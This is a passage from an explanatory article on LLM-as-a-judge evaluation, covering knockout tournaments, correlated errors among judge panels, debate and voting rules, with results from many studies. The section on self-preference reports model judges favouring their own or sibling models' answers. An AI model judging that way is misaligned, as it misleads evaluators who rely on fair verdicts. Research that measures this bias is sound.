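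Seeding by earlier results is a milder version of this problem. Sports organizers often place the strongest players far apart in the bracket so that they meet late. *The "No Justice in the Universe" Phenomenon* (Hegarty, Martinsson and Wedin, 2018) describes an eight-player example by Allen Schwenk in which this standard seeding gives the second-best player a higher chance of winning than the best, even though the seeds match the players' true order. If an evaluator seeded answers with scores from a biased judge, the bracket could add that judge's bias to any bias in the matches. Hegarty and colleagues call a random draw the obvious remedy.

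A judge with a fixed bonus and no noise ranks the candidates in a consistent order, so the top candidate wins under any draw. Getting the same winner from several draws therefore shows that the judge is consistent, but its ranking could still be wrong.

### Tournaments with real judges

The fullest recent test is of Guan and Du's Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments, the knockout in which five judges vote on every match, each judging one aspect of the solutions. Guan and Du tested it on five kinds of task, with three models writing the solutions and eight candidates per problem. It gave the best result in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and model, compared with three other ways of choosing: taking the most common answer, using a trained reward model, and having the same five judges approve or reject each solution separately.

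They also ran two versions without the aspects, in which the judge only picked the better solution, either once per match or five times. The table shows the percentage of problems solved when GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions and the smaller GPT-5-mini judged them. The first two columns are mathematics competitions, the third is very hard multiple-choice questions, and the fourth is a task that requires a legal chess move.

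| Method of choosing | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Chess validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 52.7 |
| Five aspects, solutions judged separately | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 |
| Knockout, one generic verdict per match | 66.7 | 28.0 | 10.3 | 59.3 |
| Knockout, five generic verdicts per match | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 61.7 |
| Knockout, five aspects per match | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 70.0 |

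Asking the same question five times added 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points, as expected if most errors persist. Asking five different questions, with the same number of verdicts, added another 4 to 13 points. Guan and Du attribute this to the varied criteria, since judges that look at different aspects are less likely to make the same mistake. Better instructions may also have helped, because some of the aspect prompts include instructions to look for calculation errors or follow the logic. One aspect prompt has the judge choose the more comprehensive and well-explained solution, which could introduce presentation bias on tasks where a wrong answer can be both.

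The generic knockout sometimes achieved almost nothing. On the chess-validity task, a single GPT-5.2 solution was right 57.3% of the time, and seven matches raised this only to 59.3%. On a second chess task, where an engine rated the suggested moves, the generic knockout's choices averaged 1.31 pawns, compared with 1.38 for a single solution, a gap small enough to be chance. But by the recursion, a knockout can be this ineffective only if the judge is close to guessing, or is wrong on many problems and right on others.

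The five-aspect vote was much more accurate, picking the correct solution in 78% to 92% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one, depending on the task and the model. There is still a real risk that a correct solution will be eliminated when correct solutions are rare. On chess validity with GPT-5.2, the vote was right in 87.9% of such matches, so a single correct solution among eight would win all three rounds about 68% of the time.

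Guan and Du reran that task as a full round-robin, with 28 matches per problem instead of seven, and chose the candidate with the most match wins, known as the Copeland winner. This solved 75.67% of the problems, compared with 70% for the knockout and 72.3% for a double-elimination format, in which a candidate is out after two losses. The ceiling was 80%, because none of the eight solutions was correct for the other 20% of problems. Guan and Du conclude that the knockout captures most of the available information. That is fair as a share of the total gain, but the round-robin cut the knockout's avoidable errors by more than half, from 10 percentage points to about 4.

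The draw mattered little in most of their tests. They tried five random draws per problem, and the results usually moved by one to three points. They explain that most problems have several correct candidates, so an unlucky draw for one doesn't remove the others. The draw mattered most on HMMT, which has only 93 problems. Results there varied by about four points with both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's scores ranged from 36.6% to 40.9% and averaged 38.1%. Judging that model's solutions separately scored 36.6%, so the effect of the draw was as large as the knockout's advantage.

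Other studies also find small differences between formats. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) trained judges to reason before giving a verdict and used them to choose among eight solutions to mathematics problems. Choosing by Elo rating was 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points more accurate than choosing by knockout in all four comparisons, and accuracies ranged from 88% to 91%. Chen and colleagues found that leagues did slightly better than knockouts in some cases and slightly worse in others. In the counseling tests by Chen, Wan and colleagues, a four-round Swiss tournament, which pairs candidates with similar records and eliminates nobody, gave nearly the same ranking as a full round-robin with about half the work.

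Agreement of this kind is weak evidence about bias, since formats that use the same judge should agree if both converge on apparent quality. Most of these tasks also have checkable answers. Guan and Du did not test summaries, long-form writing or code, where they expect their method to help most and where a judge has less to check and more room to reward style. On checkable problems, the main danger is that the judge can't tell which answer is right. Chen and colleagues ran their knockout again on just the graduate-level science questions where the judge had earlier done better than chance on mixed pairs, and accuracy rose from 55% to 80% as they added candidates. With the same mixture of models, accuracy over all the questions rose only from 45% to 55%.

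A knockout can also make scores less accurate for the candidates that survive longest. In *Knockout LLM Assessment*, Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025) had a judge score both answers in every match and gave each answer its average score over the tournament. Averaged over three small and medium-sized Llama judges and two kinds of material, the correlation with expert scores rose from 0.41 when answers were scored alone to 0.48 with the tournament. Scores for answers that reached later rounds were more accurate on university exams but less accurate on translations, where the correlation was 0.15 for later-round answers and 0.23 for those eliminated in the first round, even after averaging over both orders of presenting the answers.

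Sandan and colleagues suggest that seeing other translations introduced noise. Selection may also have contributed, since a translation can advance because it is good or because the judge overrates it. Later rounds therefore contain a larger share of overrated translations, and the same judge repeats the mistake when scoring them again. The surviving translations probably also differ less in quality, which lowers a correlation even if the judge is no worse, but that should have affected the exam answers too.

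Guan and Du come closest to directly testing how a bias passes through a knockout, although they meant their method as a way for users to express preferences. They added a sixth judge that favored concise solutions, and counted its vote up to three times as much as each of the other five. On AIME, the average length of the winning solution fell by 13% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% with GPT-5.2. A judge that favored aggressive chess moves increased the number of winning moves that were checks or captures by 36% and 42%. On the mathematics problems, the added preference reduced the number of correct answers by at most three in any setting, apparently because the other judges still outvoted it when a solution was clearly wrong. Running the same weighted votes through a league would show whether elimination strengthened the added preference.

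## Are the judges on a panel independent enough for voting to help?

Guan and Du gained much more from asking five different questions about a match than from asking one question five times. Evaluators likewise build panels from different companies' models, hoping the judges will make different mistakes. A vote among them helps less the more often they make the same mistakes.

### Counting overlapping votes

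Each judge's record has a 1 for every item it gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right. The correlation between two judges' records is 0 if their errors coincide as often as they would by chance, and 1 if the judges are always wrong on the same items. If two judges are each wrong on 32% of items and their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 10% of items. If the correlation is 0.39 instead, both are wrong on about 19%, and when one is wrong, the other is also wrong 59% of the time.

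Now average the records of k judges. If each record has variance v and the mean correlation between pairs of judges is r, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{v}{k}\,\big(1 + (k-1)\,r\big)$$

The average of n independent judges would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes, a formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

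Nine judges with r = 0.391 therefore count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is about 2.6 here, so no panel with this much correlation can count as three independent judges.

| Judges | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
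| No limit | 10 | 5 | 2.6 |

A panel with two effective votes is still better than a single judge. At r = 0.391, averaging nine judges removes 54% of the variance of a single judge's errors, and averaging infinitely many would remove 61%.

A panel with a high effective number can still share a bias, because correlation measures whether judges err on the same items, not how often they err. On the misleading items in the earlier example, nine judges count as nine full votes because they err independently, yet their majority is right only 27% of the time. If an evaluator mixes these items with four times as many ordinary ones, errors cluster on the misleading items, so the correlation rises to about 0.06 and the same nine judges count as six. A shared bias raises the correlation only if it affects some items more than others.

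### Nine judges, about two votes

The 0.391 figure comes from Kohli, who tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In the main test, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each item, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The 1,000 items were divided equally among those with low, medium and high disagreement between people.

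Kohli repeated the test on a second collection of sentence pairs, on a task that involves choosing between two hypotheses, and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers to a prompt. To predict how well independent judges would do, he simulated votes in which each judge kept its own pattern of errors at each level of difficulty but erred independently of the others.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
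|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Two hypotheses (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Two answers (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel scored 8 to 22 percentage points lower than a vote of independent judges would have on the first three tests, and about 7 points lower on RewardBench. It beat its best member only on the first test, by a margin well within noise.

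The judges' errors were concentrated on a few items. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of them, compared with an expected 0.02% under independence. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, since the panel was right on only 63% of the items where the judges disagreed.

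Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of the sample on which people disagreed most, and on 22 of them no answer had the support of half the human annotators. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, because the nine judges still counted as only 2.7 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

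The evidence that the errors share a direction is weaker. The judges wrongly answered "contradiction" on 26 of the 51 items, but chance alone would produce about 21 such cases. Only one item in six really was a contradiction, and on each of the others a random wrong answer would be "contradiction" half the time.

Kohli estimates that a panel of people counts as 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the models. This comparison favors people because their own majority defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them share doesn't count as an error.

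Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce the overlap. Pairs from the same family had a correlation only 0.05 higher than other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number fell to 1.9, apparently because good judges tend to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Changing the wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the output made almost no difference.

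More sophisticated weighting barely helped either. Giving more weight to judges with higher measured accuracy raised the MNLI result from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement lowered it to 70.7%, though on AlphaNLI the same method recovered about a tenth of the shortfall. Weights that also accounted for the correlations recovered a fifth of the shortfall on RewardBench but made the AlphaNLI result worse. Weighting can't help where all the judges are wrong, because it only changes which judges prevail in a split vote.

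### Juries against their best members

Other 2026 studies have found the same on different tasks. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small open models check answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions against reference solutions, with almost 65,000 verdicts per judge. They formed all ten possible three-judge juries from the five best models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. A majority vote of three independent judges, each as accurate as Phi-4, would have been right about 97% of the time. All five models came from two families, Phi-4 and Qwen 3, so a more varied jury might have gained more.

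*STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 judge configurations on how plausible an event is. In one set of sentences, a goalie catching a soccer ball by hand is clearly plausible, a hockey player doing so is somewhat implausible, and a ballerina doing so is clearly implausible. The best judge classified only 57% of the somewhat implausible cases correctly. Among the configurations that passed a test of agreement with people, the mean correlation between errors was 0.49, which means a panel of them is worth at most about two independent votes. Every configuration missed the same 5 of 30 hard items, so no voting rule could have recovered them.

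*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with a decision model called Jev. The median verdict of three or four judges was not significantly better than the most accurate single judge on any data set. On 83 items where Jev was confidently wrong, the median of three language models gave the same wrong answer 82 times. This overlap is striking for judges of different kinds, but some of the reference labels may be wrong, which would make accurate judges appear to err together.

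### Replacing the judge

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, examined the common practice of checking a comparison by repeating it with another company's judge when there are no human labels. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, but later dropped a sixth judge and changed the majority-vote rule. Five current models judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles among nine chatbots from 2025, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. Each battle had one human vote.

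Kendall's τ measures how well each judge's ranking matched the human one, with 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation. Nine chatbots make 36 pairs, so τ can be converted into the number of pairs that the judge and the humans ordered differently.

| Judge | Kendall's τ | Pairs ordered differently from voters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 |
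| Majority of all five | 0.78 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 |

The majority vote did worse than the two best judges and better than the other three. Three of the five judges came from Anthropic, so the panel wasn't especially diverse. The larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the smallest one did. That doesn't make them worse judges, because they may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

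Collecting more verdicts from the same judge often didn't help. On the 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human preference, at most 100 battles per pair were enough for human votes to consistently favor the same chatbot. Opus failed to reliably favor that chatbot on 8 pairs and Luna on 16, as one would expect if the obstacle were bias rather than noise.

Han and Kim then asked whether a conclusion is more trustworthy when judges from two companies share it. They used the three cheaper judges and counted only statistically significant conclusions about the 23 pairs. On average, 80% of a single judge's conclusions matched the human one, compared with 90% of the conclusions that two judges shared. The whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Luna alone reached 14 conclusions and got 7 right. Requiring either of the other judges to agree with Luna left 8 conclusions, 7 of them right,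 and no conclusion on the other 15 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite each got 22 of 23 right alone and made the same mistake on the remaining pair, so requiring them to agree gained nothing.

An evaluator without human votes can't tell these cases apart. Frequent disagreement suggests that at least one judge is poor, but it doesn't show which one.

The three cheaper judges also disagreed with the human voter together more often than independence would predict. In the 2,351 battles where all three picked a winner, all three disagreed with the vote 15.8% of the time, compared with an expected 3.5%. Han and Kim caution that a shared bias can't be separated from voter noise with only one vote per battle. If three judges always picked the answer that most people would prefer, but one voter in five had unusual taste or clicked carelessly, all three judges would disagree with the voter 20% of the time.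 Multiplying their separate disagreement rates would give only 0.8%, so the judges would seem to share errors even though they had made none.

The same caution applies to a September 2026 analysis by Arena, which Han and Kim summarize. Twelve models judged 1,460 English-language battles from 2026 and agreed with one another far more than with the voters. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter chose it only 60.6% of the time. Unanimity among models therefore predicts one person's preference poorly, but it could better predict what most people would prefer. Collecting several votes on each battle would distinguish voter noise from a bias shared by the judges, since the noise would average out and the bias would remain.

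In Han and Kim's data, noise probably explains much of the overlap. When verdicts were averaged over many battles, the three judges reached the same wrong conclusion about only one of the 23 pairs.

### Self-preference on a mixed panel

Most current judges seem to have the self-preference that a mixed panel is meant to offset. Arena found that judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do, and that most also favor sibling models. The medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models from four families answer 620 questions from physicians and then rank all eight answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Hiding the models' names didn't prevent this, and revealing them slightly weakened it.

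Such favoritism is hard to measure because a judge's own family may have written the better answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from the same four families in 9,312 trials. They measured a family's bias as the extra support its answers got from its own judge compared with the other judges. Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 percentage points, and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4. Comparing the support each judge gave its own family with the support it gave the other families puts Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at zero, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

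The average judge gave its own family 55% support, compared with 50% for a typical candidate. On a panel with one judge from each of the four families, this bonus of about 5 points shrinks to 1.3. A candidate from a fifth family, which has no judge on the panel, stays 1.3 points behind. That is slightly more than the typical gap of 1.1 points between neighboring models in one snapshot of the top ten on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot leaderboard. The two percentages measure somewhat different things, so the comparison is only rough.

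Awuni and colleagues advise against letting one candidate's family dominate the panel. A panel with one judge related to one of the candidates reached a different outcome from the balanced panel in 18.5% of pairwise comparisons. Favoritism can't explain all of these differences, because the judges reversed 55% of their verdicts when the order of the answers changed, and removing one family from the balanced panel also changed between 2% and 13% of outcomes.

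A panel with one judge from each company isn't necessarily balanced either, because the judges' biases differ in strength and sometimes in direction. The next table, based on Han and Kim's measurements, shows how much more support, in percentage points, each judge gave a company's chatbots than human voters did.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
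| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |
| Average | +4.1 | +6.8 | +2.7 | −12.2 | −12.0 |

Haiku marks down chatbots from Anthropic, its own developer, and the judge that most favors Anthropic comes from OpenAI. Averaging the five judges' scores cancels most of the disagreement about Anthropic and OpenAI but leaves Mistral and Alibaba about 12 points too low by the voters' standard, because every judge errs in the same direction on them. Neither company has a judge on the panel, but that may not explain the low scores. Each had only one chatbot in the sample, and voters may have liked something about those two chatbots that all five judges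 discount.

Stronger judges won't necessarily solve the problem. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and found that stronger ones often had a larger self-preference. But some reported self-preference may be ordinary error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for judges' mistakes on hard questions, and only 51% of initial findings remained statistically significant. A model that can't answer a question may accept its own wrong answer, but it might accept the same wrong answer from any other source. A panel offsets that kind of error only if another member can answer the question.

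### Does discussion help?

In a debate, judges read one another's verdicts and arguments and may then revise their own verdicts. This could help if correct arguments are more persuasive than wrong ones. Otherwise, debate makes the judges agree more without making them more accurate, and the evaluator sees a consensus where a vote without debate would have shown a split.

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured four biases in debates among judges: favoring a position, favoring length, following a supposed majority opinion, and a bias connected with written-out reasoning. The biases rose sharply after the initial debate and stayed high in later rounds. Panels in which a separate "meta-judge" worked from the other judges' verdicts resisted the biases better. Adding one judge that used PINE, a debiasing method, reduced the biases in debates but helped less with a meta-judge.

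Laddha and colleagues tested debates of up to five rounds among three judges, who critiqued one another and revised their verdicts. Every debate was less accurate than its strongest member working alone. The best debate among different models was 3.3 points less accurate, but weaker members might have lowered the accuracy of a simple vote too. A fairer test used three copies of the same model, Qwen3-4B, at different levels of randomness. The debate scored 87.0%, against 87.8% for the model alone. They suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives judges little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread to a judge that had been correct. They tested only one debate procedure, on questions with reference answers. Discussion might do better on open-ended work, where one judge can point out something that another missed.

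### Why use a panel at all?

A panel that only matches its best member can still be a sensible choice because the evaluator doesn't have to know in advance which judge is best, as with Verga and colleagues' panel. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% and the panel reached 72.0%. In Han and Kim's study, the judges' average τ was 0.66, compared with 0.78 for the majority vote, and an evaluator relying on a single judge could have picked Luna, whose τ was 0.17.

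The best judge also changes with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was Kohli's best judge on SNLI, 6.5 points ahead of the panel. On MNLI, a very similar task, it was right 68.3% of the time, almost 4 points below the panel. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, Phi-4 was the best of 16 models at checking answers but only ninth at scoring conversations, where Phi-4-Reasoning came first.

A set of human labels can identify the best judge, but it may have to be large. Kohli's top two judges on MNLI differed by 1.7 points. If their errors had the average correlation, it would take about 3,300 labeled items for that gap to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The 7.4-point gap between his best and worst judges would need fewer than 200. A small set of labels is therefore more useful for removing a bad judge than for choosing between two good ones.

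Accuracy alone doesn't show which judge to remove, though. Dropping any one of six judges from Kohli's panel made it more accurate on MNLI. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was more accurate than four of the others but often made the same mistakes as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. The effective number of votes wouldn't have identified Gemini as the one to remove either, since it fell slightly without Gemini.

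## Does the voting rule matter when judges are biased?

The panels discussed so far mostly decided each question by simple majority. With three or more candidates, there are several rules for combining the judges' rankings, and they can produce different winners. Social choice theory studies these rules, originally for elections, but it applies equally well to a panel of models. A good rule can limit how much one outlier judge distorts the result, but it does very little about a bias that most of the judges share.

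### Four rules and five judges

Suppose three judges rank A first, B second and C third, while two judges rank B first, C second and A last.

Majority comparison pairs the candidates two at a time, and the one that more judges prefer wins each pairing. A beats B three votes to two, A beats C three to two, and B beats C five to zero. A candidate that beats every other, as A does here, is a Condorcet winner.

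Copeland's rule, which Guan and Du used for their round-robin, ranks candidates by how many others they beat, so A scores two, B one and C zero. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) traces this method to the thirteenth-century writer Ramon Llull. The paper applies a version of the rule to translations, and a language model compares every pair in both orders.

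The Borda count gives a candidate one point for each candidate that a judge ranks below it. A gets two points from each of three judges, for a total of six. B gets one point from each of those three and two from each of the other two, for a total of seven. C gets two points in total, so B wins.

Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counting one each time a judge puts a pair in the opposite order. The ranking A, B, C has four disagreements, because two judges put B above A and two put C above A. The ranking B, A, C has five, and every other ranking has at least six, so A comes first.

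B wins the Borda count because no judge ranks it last, while two of the five rank A last. The rules can disagree even more, as in a five-candidate example from *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair* (2026) where Copeland, Borda and Kemeny produce three different rankings.

### One extreme judge

Suppose four judges score answer X 7 and answer Y 6, while a fifth scores X 1 and Y 10. Y has the higher average, 6.8 to 5.8, but X wins a vote four to one. If the fifth judge comes from the company whose model wrote Y, the vote has worked well, because that judge's nine-point gap counted no more than each of the others' one-point gaps.

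The same scores could also come from a panel where only the fifth judge noticed that X recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. Voting ignores how strong a preference is, even when a judge has good reason to feel strongly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. For the poorer minority, that information could determine whether they can afford college. Most comparisons would favor leaving the grant out, although mentioning it does more good on average. The paper also proves that no deterministic method can always rank options by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

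The Borda count offers less protection against an extreme judge, because one judge can move a candidate down many places. Suppose there are six candidates. Four judges rank X first and Y second, and the fifth ranks Y first and X last. X gets five points from each of the four judges and none from the fifth, or 20 in total. Y gets four points from each of the four and five from the fifth, or 21 in total. Y wins even though four of the five judges prefer X. Under Copeland's or Kemeny's rule, X wins, because it beats every other candidate four to one.

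Ordinary self-preference wouldn't change the result, because moving Y from second place to first gains it only one point. The fifth judge would also have to rank X below candidates that all the other judges rank lower than X.

Copeland's rule is vulnerable in a different way. Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg (2016), in *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules*, studied sports tournaments in which one player deliberately loses to another. Under Copeland's rule, if all the players have the same number of wins, reversing one match puts one of its two players ahead of everyone else. In a randomly drawn knockout, fixing a match adds at most 1/3 to the probability that one of the two players wins the tournament. A judge who gets one comparison wrong has the same effect on the result as a player who deliberately loses.

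### When most of the panel leans the same way

Suppose X is sound, Y is worse but polished, and four of the five judges prefer Y because of its polish. All four rules put Y first. A more sophisticated voting rule can't fix this, because the same five rankings could come from a panel where Y really is better. The evaluator needs outside information, such as reliable human labels, to tell the two cases apart.

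Voting can even do worse than averaging here. Suppose X is better by one point. Two judges score the answers correctly, and the other three add 1.5 points to Y for polish. Those three have Y ahead by half a point, so Y wins the vote three to two. In the average scores, X is still ahead:

$$\frac{2 \times 1 - 3 \times 0.5}{5} = 0.1$$

A majority vote between two answers is unaffected by a bias that only a minority of judges hold, however strong it is. But a bias held by the majority can decide the vote even if it is barely strong enough to change each judge's preference. An average of the judges' scores shifts in proportion to the panel's total bias, so voting is safer when a few judges are strongly biased, and averaging is safer when many are mildly biased. Because model judges' errors overlap so much, voting isn't necessarily the more cautious choice.

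### What a voting rule estimates

Condorcet's jury theorem covers a choice between two options. Young (1988) explains in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that Condorcet also proposed a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking of several options.

Suppose a judge orders any two candidates correctly with probability p, which is greater than one half, and each verdict is independent of the others. If a proposed true order disagrees with D of the N verdicts, the probability of getting those verdicts is

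$$p^{N-D}(1-p)^{D} = p^N\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{D}$$

The fraction in brackets is less than one, so each disagreement makes the proposed order less likely. If all orders were equally likely beforehand, the most likely order is the one with the fewest disagreements, which is the order Kemeny's rule picks. For the five judges above, if p is 0.7, the order A, B, C is 2.3 times as likely as B, A, C.

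The most likely order does not always put the candidate most likely to be best first. Condorcet argued that a majority winner, if there is one, is the most likely to be best, but Young points out that the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate. In the example with five judges, the orders with A first have four and nine disagreements, and those with B first have five and six. If p is 0.7, A has a 62% chance of being best and B has a 37% chance. If p is 0.55, B is slightly ahead, at 44% to 40%. They are equally likely to be best when p is about 0.59. The better rule therefore depends on how accurate the judges are, even when they are unbiased.

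A shared bias violates the assumption that p, the probability that a verdict is correct, is greater than one half. Suppose the judges like polish so much that they pick a sound answer over a polished one only 40% of the time. Then (1 − p)/p is 1.5, so each of these verdicts that disagrees with a proposed order makes that order *more* likely. The best estimate of the true order would reverse these verdicts. Kemeny's rule counts them as they are, so with more verdicts it approaches the order of apparent quality. To reverse the right verdicts, an evaluator would need to know which pairs the bias affects.

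### Bradley-Terry as a Borda count

A statistical ranking doesn't look like an election, but the Bradley-Terry model is closely related to the Borda count. Suppose every pair of candidates meets equally often, and let w_ij be the share of its matches against j that candidate i wins. The fitted strengths r are the ones for which each candidate's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_{j \ne i} s(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}$$

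If A has a higher fitted strength than B, the model predicts that A does better than B against every other opponent and wins more than half of the matches between the two. A's predicted total wins are therefore higher. Predicted and actual totals are equal, so A must also have won more matches, and ranking by fitted strength gives the same order as ranking by total wins.

If each judge compares every pair once and follows its own ranking, each win is worth one Borda point. In the five-judge example, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 70% and C 20%. The fitted model scores B about 0.3 units above A and predicts that B would win 58% of their matches, although A won 60% of them. A league with a mixed panel is therefore vulnerable, like the Borda count, to a judge that ranks a strong candidate last.

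Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a verdict but isn't in the fitted model, such as which judge gave it or which criterion that judge used. If the pairs are sampled evenly, the fit ranks candidates by Borda count, even if the verdicts don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Hidden context can change the order of average quality if it affects some candidates more than others, but under mild conditions it leaves that order unchanged if it adds the same kind of random error to every candidate.

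The researchers tested this on human comparisons of chatbot answers, some judged for helpfulness and the others for harmlessness. They trained models to predict these preferences, then gave the models pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. The model trained on the helpfulness comparisons picked the harmful answer 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on the harmlessness comparisons and 25% for the model trained on both.

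A single fitted strength doesn't show whether the judges applied different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models to estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range would indicate disagreement. In one version, ranking answers by the bottom of the range instead of the average reduced the preference for harmful answers from 32% to 13%, with no change in accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons. This approach can reveal a bias that only some judges have, but not one they all share, because a shared bias produces no disagreement.

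### Cycles

Pairwise majority votes can form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even if every judge is consistent. For example, if three judges rank the candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each of these wins is by two votes to one.

Judges that assess different things are especially likely to produce cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures of AI models' accuracy and efficiency as voters. It found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, although it counted a subject if any three measures produced even one cycle. A panel whose members each judge a different aspect of an answer could also produce cycles.

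A single model's preferences can also be inconsistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4% of instructions produced inconsistent preferences among three models of clearly different strength, and 8% did among three similar ones. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in every case. Position bias was one cause, but GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were also inconsistent on some instructions where swapping the order of the answers didn't change any of them.

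When Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged the verdicts over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the models, but the win rates didn't fit a single scale. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their direct comparisons, yet GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o only 68%. Ranking models by their win rate against Claude 3 Opus would therefore put GPT-4-Turbo above GPT-4o, even though the two tie when compared directly.

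Using each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline produced 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all of them, and on average two rankings agreed on 61% of the models' positions.

A round-robin doesn't depend on one opponent. With a Bradley-Terry fit, it raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4% when both methods corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. The table converts Kendall's τ into the number of model pairs, out of 190, that the judge and the human voters ordered differently.

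| Method | Without length correction | With length correction |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed baseline | 35 | 17 |
| Round-robin with Bradley-Terry | 30 | 13 |

The round-robin removed four or five disagreements and the length correction removed 17 or 18, so in this case reducing one known bias helped much more than improving the tournament. The comparison may favor the correction somewhat, because the human ranking was also adjusted for style.

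Cycles still occur with more recent judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had models compare long answers to questions and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

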